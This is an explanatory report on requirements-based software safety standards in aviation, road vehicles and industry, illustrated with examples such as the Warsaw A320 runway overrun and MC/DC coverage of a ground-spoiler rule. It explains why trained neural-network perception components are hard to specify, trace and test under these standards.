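# Requirements-based safety standards and perception components learned from data

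## What do safety standards ask of software, and why do they begin with requirements?

Software safety standards set out what developers must do, and what evidence they must keep, before a regulator or customer will accept that a machine is safe to use. Aviation, road vehicles, railways and industrial plant each have their own standards, but the method is much the same. Developers write down what must be true in the world for the system to be safe (a requirement). From that they derive what each component must do at its inputs and outputs (a specification), then build to the specification and check the product against it. This method is hard to apply to software that has learned its task from data, because nobody wrote it line by line. The main example is the perception component, which turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead".

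### From hazard to test

An aircraft taxiing at a busy airport must keep out of areas marked by no-entry signs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a braking aid for this situation. A forward-facing camera films the route, software searches the images for signs, and the aid alerts the crew as the aircraft approaches one.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm; aviation engineers usually call it a "failure condition". One hazard here is that the alert stops working without the crew knowing. Severity is a judgement of how bad the worst credible outcome would be. In Pai's example the severity is minor, because the pilots are already looking out for signs and the alert is only a backup.

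The severity determines both the highest acceptable probability of the hazard, called the quantitative safety objective, and the rigour required in development, called the assurance level. The effects and probabilities below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aircraft from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The last column gives the software level that normally goes with each.

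| Severity | Typical worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
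| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The level depends on how the software is used, so the same software can need quite different levels. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel imagine three products built around one sign-reading neural network. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot and needs level D. The second, which brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a warning, needs level C. The third steers an aircraft with no pilot and needs level B or A.

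The requirement is to alert the crew early enough for them to stop before the sign. Pai's corresponding specification is that the software detects signs from up to 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and about 20 more under maximum braking. Stopping therefore takes about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or a little over a second, for detecting the sign. This calculation is an example of validation, which means checking that a requirement or specification is the right one. Verification means checking that the product meets it. If someone had mistakenly specified 60 metres, a flawless detector would pass every test, but the aircraft would stop six metres past the sign.

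Traceability means keeping recorded links, in both directions, between requirements, design, code and tests. Going down the links, a reviewer can see whether anyone has forgotten the 85 metres. Going up, the same reviewer can find code that serves no requirement at all, and somebody then has to justify it or take it out. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reads the aviation rules for reviewing software requirements in just this way: nothing left out, nothing extraneous put in. (A real project has several more layers than this example.)

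### The families of standards

Aircraft developers work mainly with two documents. ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers the aircraft and its systems, including how to validate requirements and verify the design. For software, it refers developers to DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. Neither document is law. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way of complying and allows others. The FAA's circular on system development, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), is still active and still names the 2010 edition, ARP4754A.

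DO-178C consists largely of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows a developer has met them. Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical software. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a history of the document, notes that Level E has none. The first version dates from 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 added levels, and DO-178C, the current version, updated that rewrite in 2011.

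Outside aviation, the parent standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems in industry. Its safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A up to ASIL D. Car engineers choose the level based on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could avert the harm. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, replaced two older rail standards in 2023 and keeps the SIL scale.

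### Random failures and systematic errors

All of these standards separate two kinds of problem. The first is random hardware failure, which is assigned a probability. For example, the power supply in the aircraft's camera may burn out. Nobody can predict when, but engineers can estimate a failure rate by running many power supplies and counting the failures. They can also combine rates. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion.

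Software does not wear out as hardware does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli state that a program's faults are present from the beginning, and that the program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Safety standards begin with requirements largely because, without a specification, there is no way to determine whether a program's behavior is a fault or is intended.

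Engineers call such faults systematic. The FAA calls them errors, meaning mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, and distinguishes them from the failures they may cause. Developers of simple systems could once find their errors by testing everything, but complex systems have too many states to test, or even to list. The FAA therefore uses development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. As Pai points out, the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. Similarly, for cars, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour at ASIL D but no matching figure for software.

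### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, by the FAA's account, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flying hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. Assuming that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, they divided this limit equally, allowing each condition to occur once per billion hours. That is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of seeing such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

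Showing by testing alone that a program meets the figure would take too long to be practical. A program that fails once in 10⁹ hours on average would run for about 114,000 years before its first failure. Running ten copies side by side would cut the wait to 11,400 years, and running 10,000 copies would cut it to a little over 11. One failure is also very weak evidence for a rate. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, and arrive at 1.14 million years for a single copy.

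Littlewood and Strigini ask what a tester may conclude from the best possible news, a long test with no failures at all. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it survives a further *t* hours after *t₀* clean ones is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀* this is one half. After 1,000 clean hours the observer should give even odds on the next 1,000, and odds of about one in a million on the next billion. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer needs a billion clean hours of testing. Classical statistics gives much the same answer. The chance of a clean run of *t* hours at failure rate λ is e^(−λ*t*), so 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about three billion clean hours. An observer can get by with less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and the conclusion then rests mainly on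 that belief.

One way people have tried to get around this is to track how a program improves as its developers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried it on a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over the first six bugs. On that trend, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Developers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

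Another idea, borrowed from hardware, is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote on the output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, reported by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

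That leaves trust in the development process, on which the assurance levels rest, and Littlewood and Strigini's argument also counts against the standards here. If a method has produced *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 11/12, far short of billion-to-one odds. Assurance levels make developers take more care where more is at stake, but nobody knows how to convert a level into a failure rate.

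Software's record in service is better than this calculation suggests. Rushby wrote in 2015 that he knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software. They had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, which is a good reason to start with the requirements. Rushby also warns that the record may be a poor guide to new kinds of system.

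Modest targets need much less testing. For Pai's minor hazard, at 10⁻³ per hour, about 3,000 failure-free hours would be enough. Testing is also more practical for software that runs rarely. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that takes one input a day, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach their very strict target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. Practice in industry is less settled than in aviation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. None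 of this helps much when a camera produces ten images a second and the hazard is catastrophic.

### How a perception model learns

Dmitriev's team took an existing type of neural network, in effect a formula with a great many adjustable numbers (weights), and used a training procedure to set the weights instead of having programmers write rules for what a runway sign looks like. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached. Here each example was an image of an airport scene plus a box marking the position and type of every sign in it. The procedure runs a small batch of images through the network and computes the loss, a single number measuring how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next batch. Dmitriev and colleagues used batches of 13 images and at most 30 passes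 through the data.

Most of the images came from a flight simulator set at four airports. The team kept 500, shuffled them, and put 55% into a training set, 15% into a validation set and 30% into a test set. Developers use only the training set to adjust the network's weights. They use the validation set to compare settings such as the batch size, which is unrelated to what safety engineers mean by validation. They hold back the test set because a network can do well on its training images by memorising them, and only new images will reveal that.

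The error that matters is the generalisation error, which is the error to expect on inputs from the real conditions of use. A test set gives an estimate of it, and the estimate is more reliable the more closely the test images resemble those conditions. Dmitriev's team took its test images from the same simulator and four airports as its training images, so it also collected about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. The team also kept enlarging the simulated data until the test score reached its target, which makes that score somewhat less independent than it looks.

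Before the network goes into service the developers freeze its weights. From then on it is deterministic: the same image always produces the same answer, and if the answer is wrong once it will be wrong every time. Chance comes in through the images, since nobody knows which ones the camera will deliver. Pai writes the probability of failure of a frozen model *f* as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

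Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(*x*) · **1**[*f*(*x*) is wrong]

The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and Pr(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs in use. Butler and Finelli had described ordinary software in nearly the same way, as a fixed program that receives a random stream of inputs. By that reasoning, a learned model's mistakes are systematic errors, for which the traditional remedy is an assurance level. But developers of learned models routinely measure how often they are wrong, and Pai expects aviation rules to require a learned component to have a quantitative safety objective, which conventional software has never needed, as well as an assurance level.

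## How is a safety requirement turned into something that can be tested?

Pai arrived at 85 metres by reasoning from a pilot's reactions and an aircraft's brakes to what a camera system must detect. The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave described the general form of this reasoning in the 1990s. Van Lamsweerde writes in *From Worlds to Machines* that many courses on requirements now teach Jackson's picture of it.

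### From the world to the machine

Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) treats a requirement as a condition on the world outside the machine, which people can state without mentioning the machine. In his lift example, the customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. The computer controlling the lift cannot move the car directly. It can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read sensors in the shaft. A specification may mention only these things, which lie at the boundary between the computer and its surroundings.

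Facts about the world connect the requirement to the specification. In Jackson's lift, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting. The sensor at each floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and once the motor stops, the car coasts upwards for another 8 inches. So the specification can be to start the motor, wait for the sensor to come on, and then stop the motor. The car ends up a quarter of an inch below the floor. If it really coasted for 12 inches, the same program would leave it almost four inches too high, even though the code contained no error.

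Jackson writes the relationship as

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where *E* is what the engineers assume about the environment, *S* is the specification and *R* is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows from *E* and *S* by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world. This lets people divide the work. Programmers can build to *S* without knowing anything about lifts, provided that somebody who does know about lifts has checked *E*.

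In *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) add that *E* and *S* must not contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof would be worthless. If *R* does not follow from *E* and *S*, the engineers can strengthen the specification, or add an assumption and show that it is true. If neither works, they have to ask the customer to accept a weaker requirement.

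Getting from *R* to *S* usually takes several steps, which engineers call refinement. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. Nobody can program this directly, because the turnstile's computer gets no signal when a visitor enters. It does get a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Since the computer cannot make anyone pay, it has to prevent unpaid entries. It can do this because every entry begins with a push and nobody can push a locked barrier. The computer keeps the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, which works as long as it locks the barrier before the next visitor can push it.

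Jackson and Zave consider refinement finished when the description mentions only events at the boundary, constrains only events that the machine controls, and never depends on what happens later. The original requirement does not meet the first condition because it mentions entries, which are not events at the boundary.

### A correct program and a false assumption

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Airliners slow down after landing partly by reverse thrust, which directs the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in the air would be catastrophic, so the aircraft had an interlock to prevent it. As Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, tells the story, the software allowed reverse thrust only while it was receiving pulses from sensors on the wheels. Atlee and colleagues lay out the reasoning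 behind such a design:

- **Requirement:** reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **Specification:** reverse thrust is available if and only if the software receives wheel pulses.
- **Sensor assumption:** the software receives wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **Runway assumption:** the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

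If the specification and both assumptions are true, the requirement must be true as well. But the runway assumption was false. The aircraft's tyres slid on a layer of water on the wet runway (aquaplaning), and the wheels did not turn. The software met its specification and blocked reverse thrust when the aircraft needed it.

More testing against the specification would not have helped, because a tester who sends no wheel pulses expects reverse thrust to stay off, and it does, so the test passes. Daniel Jackson advises stating the critical property in terms of the aircraft being on the ground, because engineers may then look harder at whether wheel pulses are equivalent to that.

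He also warns that this version is simplified, and the official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes a different interlock. The reversers could not operate until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground in the ordinary sense but did not meet the software's condition, and it used up 755 metres of runway. It left the far end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. Other causes were that the aircraft came in about 20 knots faster than recommended, with a tailwind, and that three of its four main tyres were considerably worn.

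The two versions have different sensors but the same mistake, a false assumption about how the sensors relate to the ground. The textbook section *Reliability requirements*, on O'Reilly's site, says that the inquiry found the braking software had worked to its specification. Rushby had this kind of case in mind when he traced airliner incidents to faulty requirements rather than faulty code. Careful engineers could write such a requirement because a stricter test for being on the ground makes reverse thrust in the air less likely but a delay after landing more likely.

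### The chain in DO-178C

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, divides the route from requirement to program into more steps than Jackson and Zave do. The table illustrates these steps with the ground spoilers of the same Airbus, which are panels on the wings that rise after landing so that the wings stop lifting and the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. According to the accident report, the spoilers extend if the crew has selected them and either the shock absorbers are compressed at both main landing gears or wheel speed is above 72 knots at both. The table uses this real condition, but its wording and the 20 milliseconds are illustrative.

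| Step | Ground spoiler example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | When the crew has selected the spoilers, they shall extend once the aircraft is on the ground, and never in the air. |
| High-level requirement | The software shall command the spoilers to extend when the crew has selected them and either both shock absorbers are compressed or both wheel speeds are above 72 knots. |
| Low-level requirement | Every 20 milliseconds, set EXTEND to true if SELECTED is true and either STRUTS is true or the lower wheel speed is above 72.0. Otherwise set EXTEND to false. |
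| Source code | A few lines that read the inputs, evaluate this condition and set EXTEND. |
| Test | With SELECTED true, STRUTS false and wheel speeds of 73 and 75, EXTEND becomes true. With speeds of 71 and 75, it stays false. |

A high-level requirement describes what the software must do, seen from outside. A low-level requirement has enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Assumptions about the world enter between the system requirement and the high-level requirement, when engineers translate "on the ground" into conditions on shock absorbers and wheel speeds. The aircraft-level process in ARP4754B is responsible for checking those assumptions. DO-178C begins after that process, so a team could meet every DO-178C objective and still build the Warsaw interlock.

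Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would mostly confirm that the code behaves as written. DO-178C also calls for tests with abnormal inputs, such as an impossible speed from a wheel sensor.

Developers often add requirements to handle abnormal inputs. For example, if the wheel-speed signal is noisy, the programmers might decide to act on it only after it has stayed above 72 knots for a full second. Nothing in the system requirement calls for this delay. DO-178C calls such an addition a "derived requirement", a confusing name because the requirement does not derive from the level above. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists the objective that requires developers to pass derived requirements back to the people responsible for the system, including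 those assessing its safety. A safety engineer should realise, as a programmer may well not, that one second is about 80 metres of runway at 154 knots, the Airbus's ground speed when its left gear touched down.

### Good requirements and complete links

Reviewers examine the requirements before anyone tests the program. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) lists DO-178C's criteria, which say that requirements must be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable, detailed enough and free of unintended functions. "The spoilers shall extend promptly" is not verifiable, because no test result could settle whether the software had complied. Replacing "promptly" with "within 0.2 seconds" makes it verifiable. Two requirements are consistent if one covers speeds above 72 knots and the other covers speeds of 72 or less. If both include exactly 72 and call for opposite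 outputs at that speed, no program can satisfy them.

Ambiguity is harder to remove, because words that seem clear often are not. Michael Jackson recommends writing down, for every basic term, a rule by which people can recognise the thing in the world. He gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where in 1979 a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A written rule for "the valve is shut" would have made this mistake harder to make. Jackson accepts that every such rule will have hard cases, and asks for rules good enough for the conditions the system will meet during its working life. He adds that a claim about a system can be no more accurate than the rules for its terms.

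Trace links can be followed forward or backward. In the spoiler example, a forward trace runs from the system requirement through both levels of software requirement to the code and the tests. If it stops early, someone has forgotten to build or test something. A backward trace starts from a line of code and leads to the requirement that code serves. If there is none, Zietsman notes, certifiers treat the code as a defect even if it works properly. A backward trace from a derived requirement ends without reaching the system requirement. This is another reason to send derived requirements to the safety engineers, who can judge whether the addition is acceptable.

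A link only records that somebody thought two items belonged together. Someone could trace the one-second delay to the wrong requirement, and a reviewer would have to read both to notice the error.

The amount of this work depends on the software level. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, lists the number of objectives at each level, and its figure for level A matches Rushby's. The last column gives the structural coverage DO-178C requires, which is how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

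| Software level | Objectives | Structural coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | Statement |
| D | 26 | None |
| E | 0 | None |

Dmitriev and colleagues count 43 of the 71 objectives as verification, and much of that work is reviewing documents. The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D. Level D developers still have to write high-level requirements and test against them, but the objectives for low-level requirements no longer apply. Only three of the objectives for verifying the design, the code and the adequacy of the tests remain.

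The levels also differ in who does the checking. Some objectives require independence, which Ansys, another toolmaker, explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. In Rapita's table, nearly half of the objectives at level A require independence, compared with only a handful at level D. So the step from B to A is larger than the two extra objectives suggest.

### What structural coverage is for

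Tracing depends on people recording the links correctly. Structural coverage is a more mechanical check, in which a tool records which parts of the code run during the requirements-based tests. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that if the tests don't run some of the code, that code may do something nobody intended, or the requirements or tests may be incomplete.

The simplest measure is statement coverage, which means that every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires each condition within a decision to take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

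The spoiler rule is a decision with three conditions:

SELECTED and (STRUTS or WHEELS)

Here WHEELS is true when wheel speed is above 72 knots at both main gears. There are eight possible combinations.

| Row | SELECTED | STRUTS | WHEELS | Extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |
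| 5 | False | True | True | No |
| 6 | False | True | False | No |
| 7 | False | False | True | No |
| 8 | False | False | False | No |

Rows 1 and 8 are enough for decision coverage, because the answer is yes in one and no in the other. But if the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the spoilers would need both compressed shock absorbers and fast wheels, and the program would still pass because it gives the right answer in both rows.

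MC/DC needs the four tests in rows 2, 3, 4 and 6. Only STRUTS differs between rows 2 and 4, and the answer changes with it. Rows 3 and 4 do the same for WHEELS, and rows 2 and 6 for SELECTED. Row 2 would expose the typing mistake, because the correct answer is yes and the faulty program outputs no. The tester could not have skipped row 2, because the faulty code also needs it for full MC/DC. The reduction in tests compared with trying every combination is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, and 11 tests are usually enough for MC/DC.

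Coverage can catch typing mistakes, but its main purpose is to expose code that no requirement explains. Suppose a programmer has added a fourth condition, "or MAINTENANCE", so that mechanics can raise the spoilers in a hangar. No requirement mentions it, so no requirements-based test ever switches it on. Statement and decision coverage are still complete, because the line runs and the decision evaluates to both true and false. MC/DC is incomplete, because MAINTENANCE has never changed the outcome. The team must then either delete the condition or write a derived requirement for it and have the safety engineers consider what happens if the maintenance switch sticks during a flight.

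Coverage does not reveal missing code. If the programmer had left out WHEELS, three tests would give full MC/DC of the remaining two conditions, and all of them could pass. Only a test written from the requirement about wheel speed would find the omission. Coverage also does not reveal false assumptions. Row 4 describes the Airbus during its nine seconds on one landing gear, with spoilers selected, the shock absorbers not both compressed, and the wheels not both above 72 knots. The test passes because the specified answer is no.

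Whether MC/DC is worth its cost is disputed. Writing in 2009 about the previous edition of the standard, Daniel Jackson called MC/DC extremely costly and said that studies had not yet substantiated its benefits. The hangar example suggests some benefit, at least for programs with complicated decisions. Neural networks have hardly any decisions in their code, so coverage provides little information about them.

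### The chain for cars

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has a similar chain under different names. It begins with a hazard analysis, which produces safety goals for the whole vehicle function. Functional safety requirements then state what must happen to achieve each goal, without specifying the technology, and engineers assign them to parts of the design. Technical safety requirements describe how the system will meet the functional ones, including how it detects faults and how quickly it reacts. Engineers then derive software and hardware safety requirements from the technical ones.

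Van Lamsweerde's example of an automatic handbrake fits this pattern, though it wasn't written with ISO 26262 in mind. The safety goal might be that a parked car must not roll away, and the functional requirement might be that the handbrake releases only when the driver wants to set off. At the technical level, the engineers need a sign of this intention, and they choose a rise in motor speed. The software requirement is then roughly van Lamsweerde's specification that the software must set the variable handBrakeCtrl to "off" when, and only when, motor.Regime is "up".

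The ASIL belongs to the safety goal, and the requirements below inherit it. Engineers may sometimes divide a requirement between independent parts of the system and give each part a lower level. This chain also differs from aviation's because it covers only safety requirements, whereas DO-178C applies to everything the software does. Like DO-178C, ISO 26262 calls for links in both directions and uses the same family of coverage measures, recommending MC/DC most strongly at ASIL D.

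The handbrake specification can fail in a similar way to the wet runway example. Van Lamsweerde points out that a motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. If a car were parked on a hill with its motor running, software that met the specification above could release the handbrake when the air conditioner started in a warm cabin, even though the software had passed all its tests.

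## Why does a learned perception component not fit?

The spoiler and handbrake rules could be wrong, but engineers could read, trace and test them. A pedestrian detector trained on images differs from these rules in several ways, most of which engineers had described by 2021. For cars, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how the standard applies to software that learns from data. For aircraft, *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) gave the views of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative. The project's members, who included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on assuring the safety of learned systems.

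### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

It is easy to state that a car must not hit pedestrians, but much harder to specify the detector, because its input is a grid of numbers. A grey image with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can take 256^1,000,000 different values, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A complete specification would determine the right answer for each of these images, whereas the spoiler decision needed eight rows.

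Engineers normally avoid such lists by writing a rule. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) try the rule that a pedestrian has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing. This rule excludes a person in a wheelchair and someone whose head is hidden behind another object. It also needs definitions of "leg" and "arm" in terms of pixels, which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". Salay and colleagues, drawing on a 2012 paper by Spanfelner and others, suggest that much of perception may be impossible to specify completely because it involves categories that people learn partly from examples.

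The conditions of use make this worse, because US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. For a camera, AVSI lists rain, icing, snow, dust, changing light and different viewing angles among these conditions, and notes that even a scratched lens could affect the result.

The difficulty depends partly on the choice of requirement. Salay and Czarnecki think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" is precise enough for programmers to implement with radar and laser sensors. Even "obstacle" has hard cases, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road. Michael Jackson would accept such cases if the rule were good enough for the conditions of use, but nobody has written a rule that good for "pedestrian". Developers instead supply examples or specify only part of the behaviour.

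### A weight has no requirement of its own

Suppose one of the detector's weights is 0.0173. If a reviewer tried to trace that weight back to a requirement, nobody could say which one. AVSI points out that engineers can extract every weight and connection in a network, but that list does not describe what the network is meant to do.

The training procedure adjusts all the weights together, so no single weight has its own function. According to AVSI, engineers can often remove more than 90% of a network with minimal effect on its performance. AVSI compares this to removing dead code. A programmer can recognise dead code by reading the program, but engineers find dispensable weights by measuring how little they contribute to the output. Retraining could also invalidate any trace links to weights. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal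 structure arbitrarily, even if the network behaves much as before.

Without backward tracing, reviewers may miss functions that nobody asked for. AVSI retells a story about a military classifier that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to distinguish overcast days from sunny ones, because the two sets of photographs were taken in different weather. The story is an urban legend, according to the page that AVSI cites. It still illustrates the risk well, because such a classifier would pass any test that used photographs from the same collection, and reading its weights would not expose the mistake.

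The code that runs the network is much easier to trace, because it consists mostly of multiplication and addition and programmers can write it from a mathematical description of the trained model. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore propose treating the trained model as the low-level requirements in DO-178C's chain. Each line of code then traces to an operation in the model in the usual way. AVSI likewise leaves this stage to the existing standards for software and hardware. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one extra check is necessary, because developers train a model on powerful computers and then run it on a much smaller one in the aircraft, and the differences between these computers can subtly change the model's behaviour.

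Traceability fails one step higher, between the model and the requirement to detect pedestrians or signs. Dmitriev and colleagues consider DO-178C's traceability objectives unachievable there. Their solution works for level D software only because that level is exempt from the objectives for low-level requirements. This is a fair use of the rules when a failure would be minor, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model.

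DO-178C also has a category for files of parameters that change what a program does without changing its code. Developers must verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, and Dmitriev and colleagues think this would be impossible if the file held the weights of a large network.

### One image can give full coverage

Each node in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The program does this for every node in a loop, so a single image runs every line of the loop. The loop's main decision, whether the total is negative, will almost certainly come out both ways, because in a large network some nodes have positive totals and others negative ones. Since this decision has only one condition, the same image also achieves MC/DC for it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which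 one randomly picked input covered 100% of the code.

Replacing all the weights with random numbers would barely change the test coverage. Full coverage therefore shows that the code runs, but not whether the network can recognise a pedestrian.

Researchers have proposed substitutes, including a count of how many nodes the tests activate and a version of MC/DC adapted to networks. These can distinguish one set of tests from another. But while a team can find out which requirement explains a line of ordinary code that the tests missed, it has no way to do this for a node that the tests never activate. A better coverage measure would not be enough without some way to trace what the nodes do.

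### Developers release errors they know about

A frozen model's errors are systematic, like ordinary bugs, but developers usually release a learned component knowing that it still makes some of them.

Salay and Czarnecki infer from ISO 26262's rules on unit testing that every failed test is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. A very low failure rate would be acceptable in hardware, but programmers can fix every software error they find.

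Suppose a detector misses 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set. In ordinary software these would be 20 bugs to fix. Developers can add the 20 images to the detector's training data, but retraining changes weights throughout the network and may cause it to miss other pedestrians. They would also need new test images, since the network would have trained on some of the old ones. They would probably report a miss rate of 0.2% instead. If the test images are a fair sample of real use, the true rate is between about 0.12% and 0.31%, with 95% confidence. Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data could ever reduce the error rate enough for a high ASIL.

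AVSI also questions whether engineers can trust a frozen network to behave repeatably when they do not fully understand its internal states. This is one of the weaker points in its analysis, because the same arithmetic on the same numbers gives the same answer whether or not anyone understands it. About five years later, Bezzecchi and colleagues described the outputs of learned models as neither random nor unpredictable.

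### Tests do not show what happens between them

The tests of the spoiler rule used wheel speeds of 71, 73 and 75 knots. Testing 140 knots was unnecessary because the code compares the speed with 72, so a reader can see that it will treat 140 the same as 73. Testers of ordinary software routinely rely on this kind of reasoning, because without it each test would be evidence about only one input.

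A reader can tell much less about what a neural network will do. For any one image, each node computes a total and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The set of nodes with positive totals determines a simple formula for the network's output, which multiplies each pixel by some number and adds the results and a constant. Another image may make a different set of nodes positive, which changes the formula. With 1,000 nodes there are up to 2^1000 such sets, or about 10^301. Two images that look identical to a person may fall under different formulas, and a reader cannot see from the weights where the formula changes.

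AVSI warned that slight changes to an input can produce unexpected and incorrect answers, and that nobody can reason through a large network by hand. It therefore wanted automatic tools that could prove that no small change would alter an answer. In 2020, tools could find harmful changes but had limited ability to prove that none existed. Bezzecchi and colleagues still list mathematical proof about networks among the methods people are exploring to satisfy European regulators.

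### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software development techniques listed in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. They assumed that developers would use learning only within individual units of software and program the rest. Of the 34 techniques that concern such units, about 40% did not apply to a learned component. The others applied directly or after some adaptation. Most of those that applied directly do not depend on how the unit works internally, for example testing it with values at the edge of the permitted range.

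This count overstates the problem in some ways. Ten of the 34 are rules for writing tidy code, such as avoiding unconditional jumps and not using one variable name for two purposes, and losing these matters little when the code is a short loop. Salay and colleagues also say that the standard favours languages like C and Java, which causes problems for other mature styles of programming as well as for learning. They suggest that the standard should state the purpose of each technique and let developers find another way to achieve it. But the count also understates the problem, because most of the strongly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, where less is at stake.

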